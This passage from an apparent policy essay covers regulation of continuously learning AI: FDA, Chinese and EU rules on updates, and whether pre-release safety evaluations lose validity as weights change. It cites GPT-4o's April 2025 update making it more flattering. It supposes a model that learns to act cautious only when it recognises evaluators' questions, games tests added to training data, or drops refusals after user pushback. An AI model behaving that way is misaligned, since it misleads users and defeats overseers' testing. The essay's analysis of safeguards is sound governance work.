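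There appears to be no public record of an authorised device that learns continuously from patients. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on these updates. But *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI, describes the devices on the market as "generally locked" after authorisation. More than 1,500 were on the market by June 2026. China's regulator is stricter and does not allow a device to keep learning while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. If retraining on new data changes performance by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version, the manufacturer has to register the device again.

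Few of these devices resemble a chatbot. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) noted in June that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. A change plan is much easier to write for software that reads one type of scan than for a model that will discuss any topic.

### When an update needs a new assessment

For high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, the European Union's AI Act has a rule much like the FDA's. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it at the initial assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A vague description could cover almost any retraining, but requiring great precision would exclude most of what a system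 might usefully learn.

That rule does not cover general-purpose models as such. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable of these models. A company that signs it commits to reassess a model when further training has materially changed what the model can do or tends to do, and to finish the assessment before releasing the change. The company also decides when to run lighter tests between these assessments and records those points in its safety framework.

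A manufacturer with an FDA plan has to say in advance which changes it will make, while a company that follows the EU code mostly has to judge afterwards whether a change was large enough to matter. The EU approach suits a model whose developers can't predict everything it will learn, but it allows bio-creep, because a month of 144 immaterial changes could add up to a material one. The company therefore needs to compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed.

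The rule for when to run new tests also matters. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o much more flattering without greatly improving its abilities. A framework that called for new tests only after a gain in dangerous capabilities would not have required any for this update.

### Do safety evaluations expire?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that evaluations done before release become less reliable if a model's weights keep changing. After enough learning, people are using a different version from the one evaluators tested. Training adjusts the same weights that make a model refuse harmful requests, so ordinary learning could unintentionally weaken its refusals.

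For example, some users push back when a coding assistant refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may come to treat pushback as a sign that a request is fine. Anyone with bad intentions could then get help by objecting to a refusal.

Testing more often may not be enough. A model could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and become more cautious only when it sees them. If the tests are added to the model's training data, it could learn to pass them without becoming safer.

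A developer can update a model often and still test each version before release. Cursor does this with its checkpoints, so users get the same version that passed the tests. A regulator could approve that procedure in advance, as the FDA does with a change plan, instead of approving every version. The developer could also keep test conversations out of the training data.

This reply works only for tests that a computer can run in an hour or two. Experts who probe a model for help with biological weapons can't repeat their work 144 times a month. A developer could run these slower tests every few months and limit how far the model may drift in between, much as Feng and colleagues proposed occasional expert reviews. The Oxford initiative suggests a similar limit, with a new evaluation whenever the model exceeds it. As with the limits described earlier, the difficulty is choosing a measure of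 drift that tracks harm.

The initiative also proposes checking the model's internal features after every update. If researchers knew which features produce refusals, they could see whether those were still working and perhaps catch a decline before it affected the model's behaviour. The initiative acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet. Even with them, a developer would need to test behaviour, because a model could keep its refusal mechanism intact but learn to classify fewer requests as harmful.
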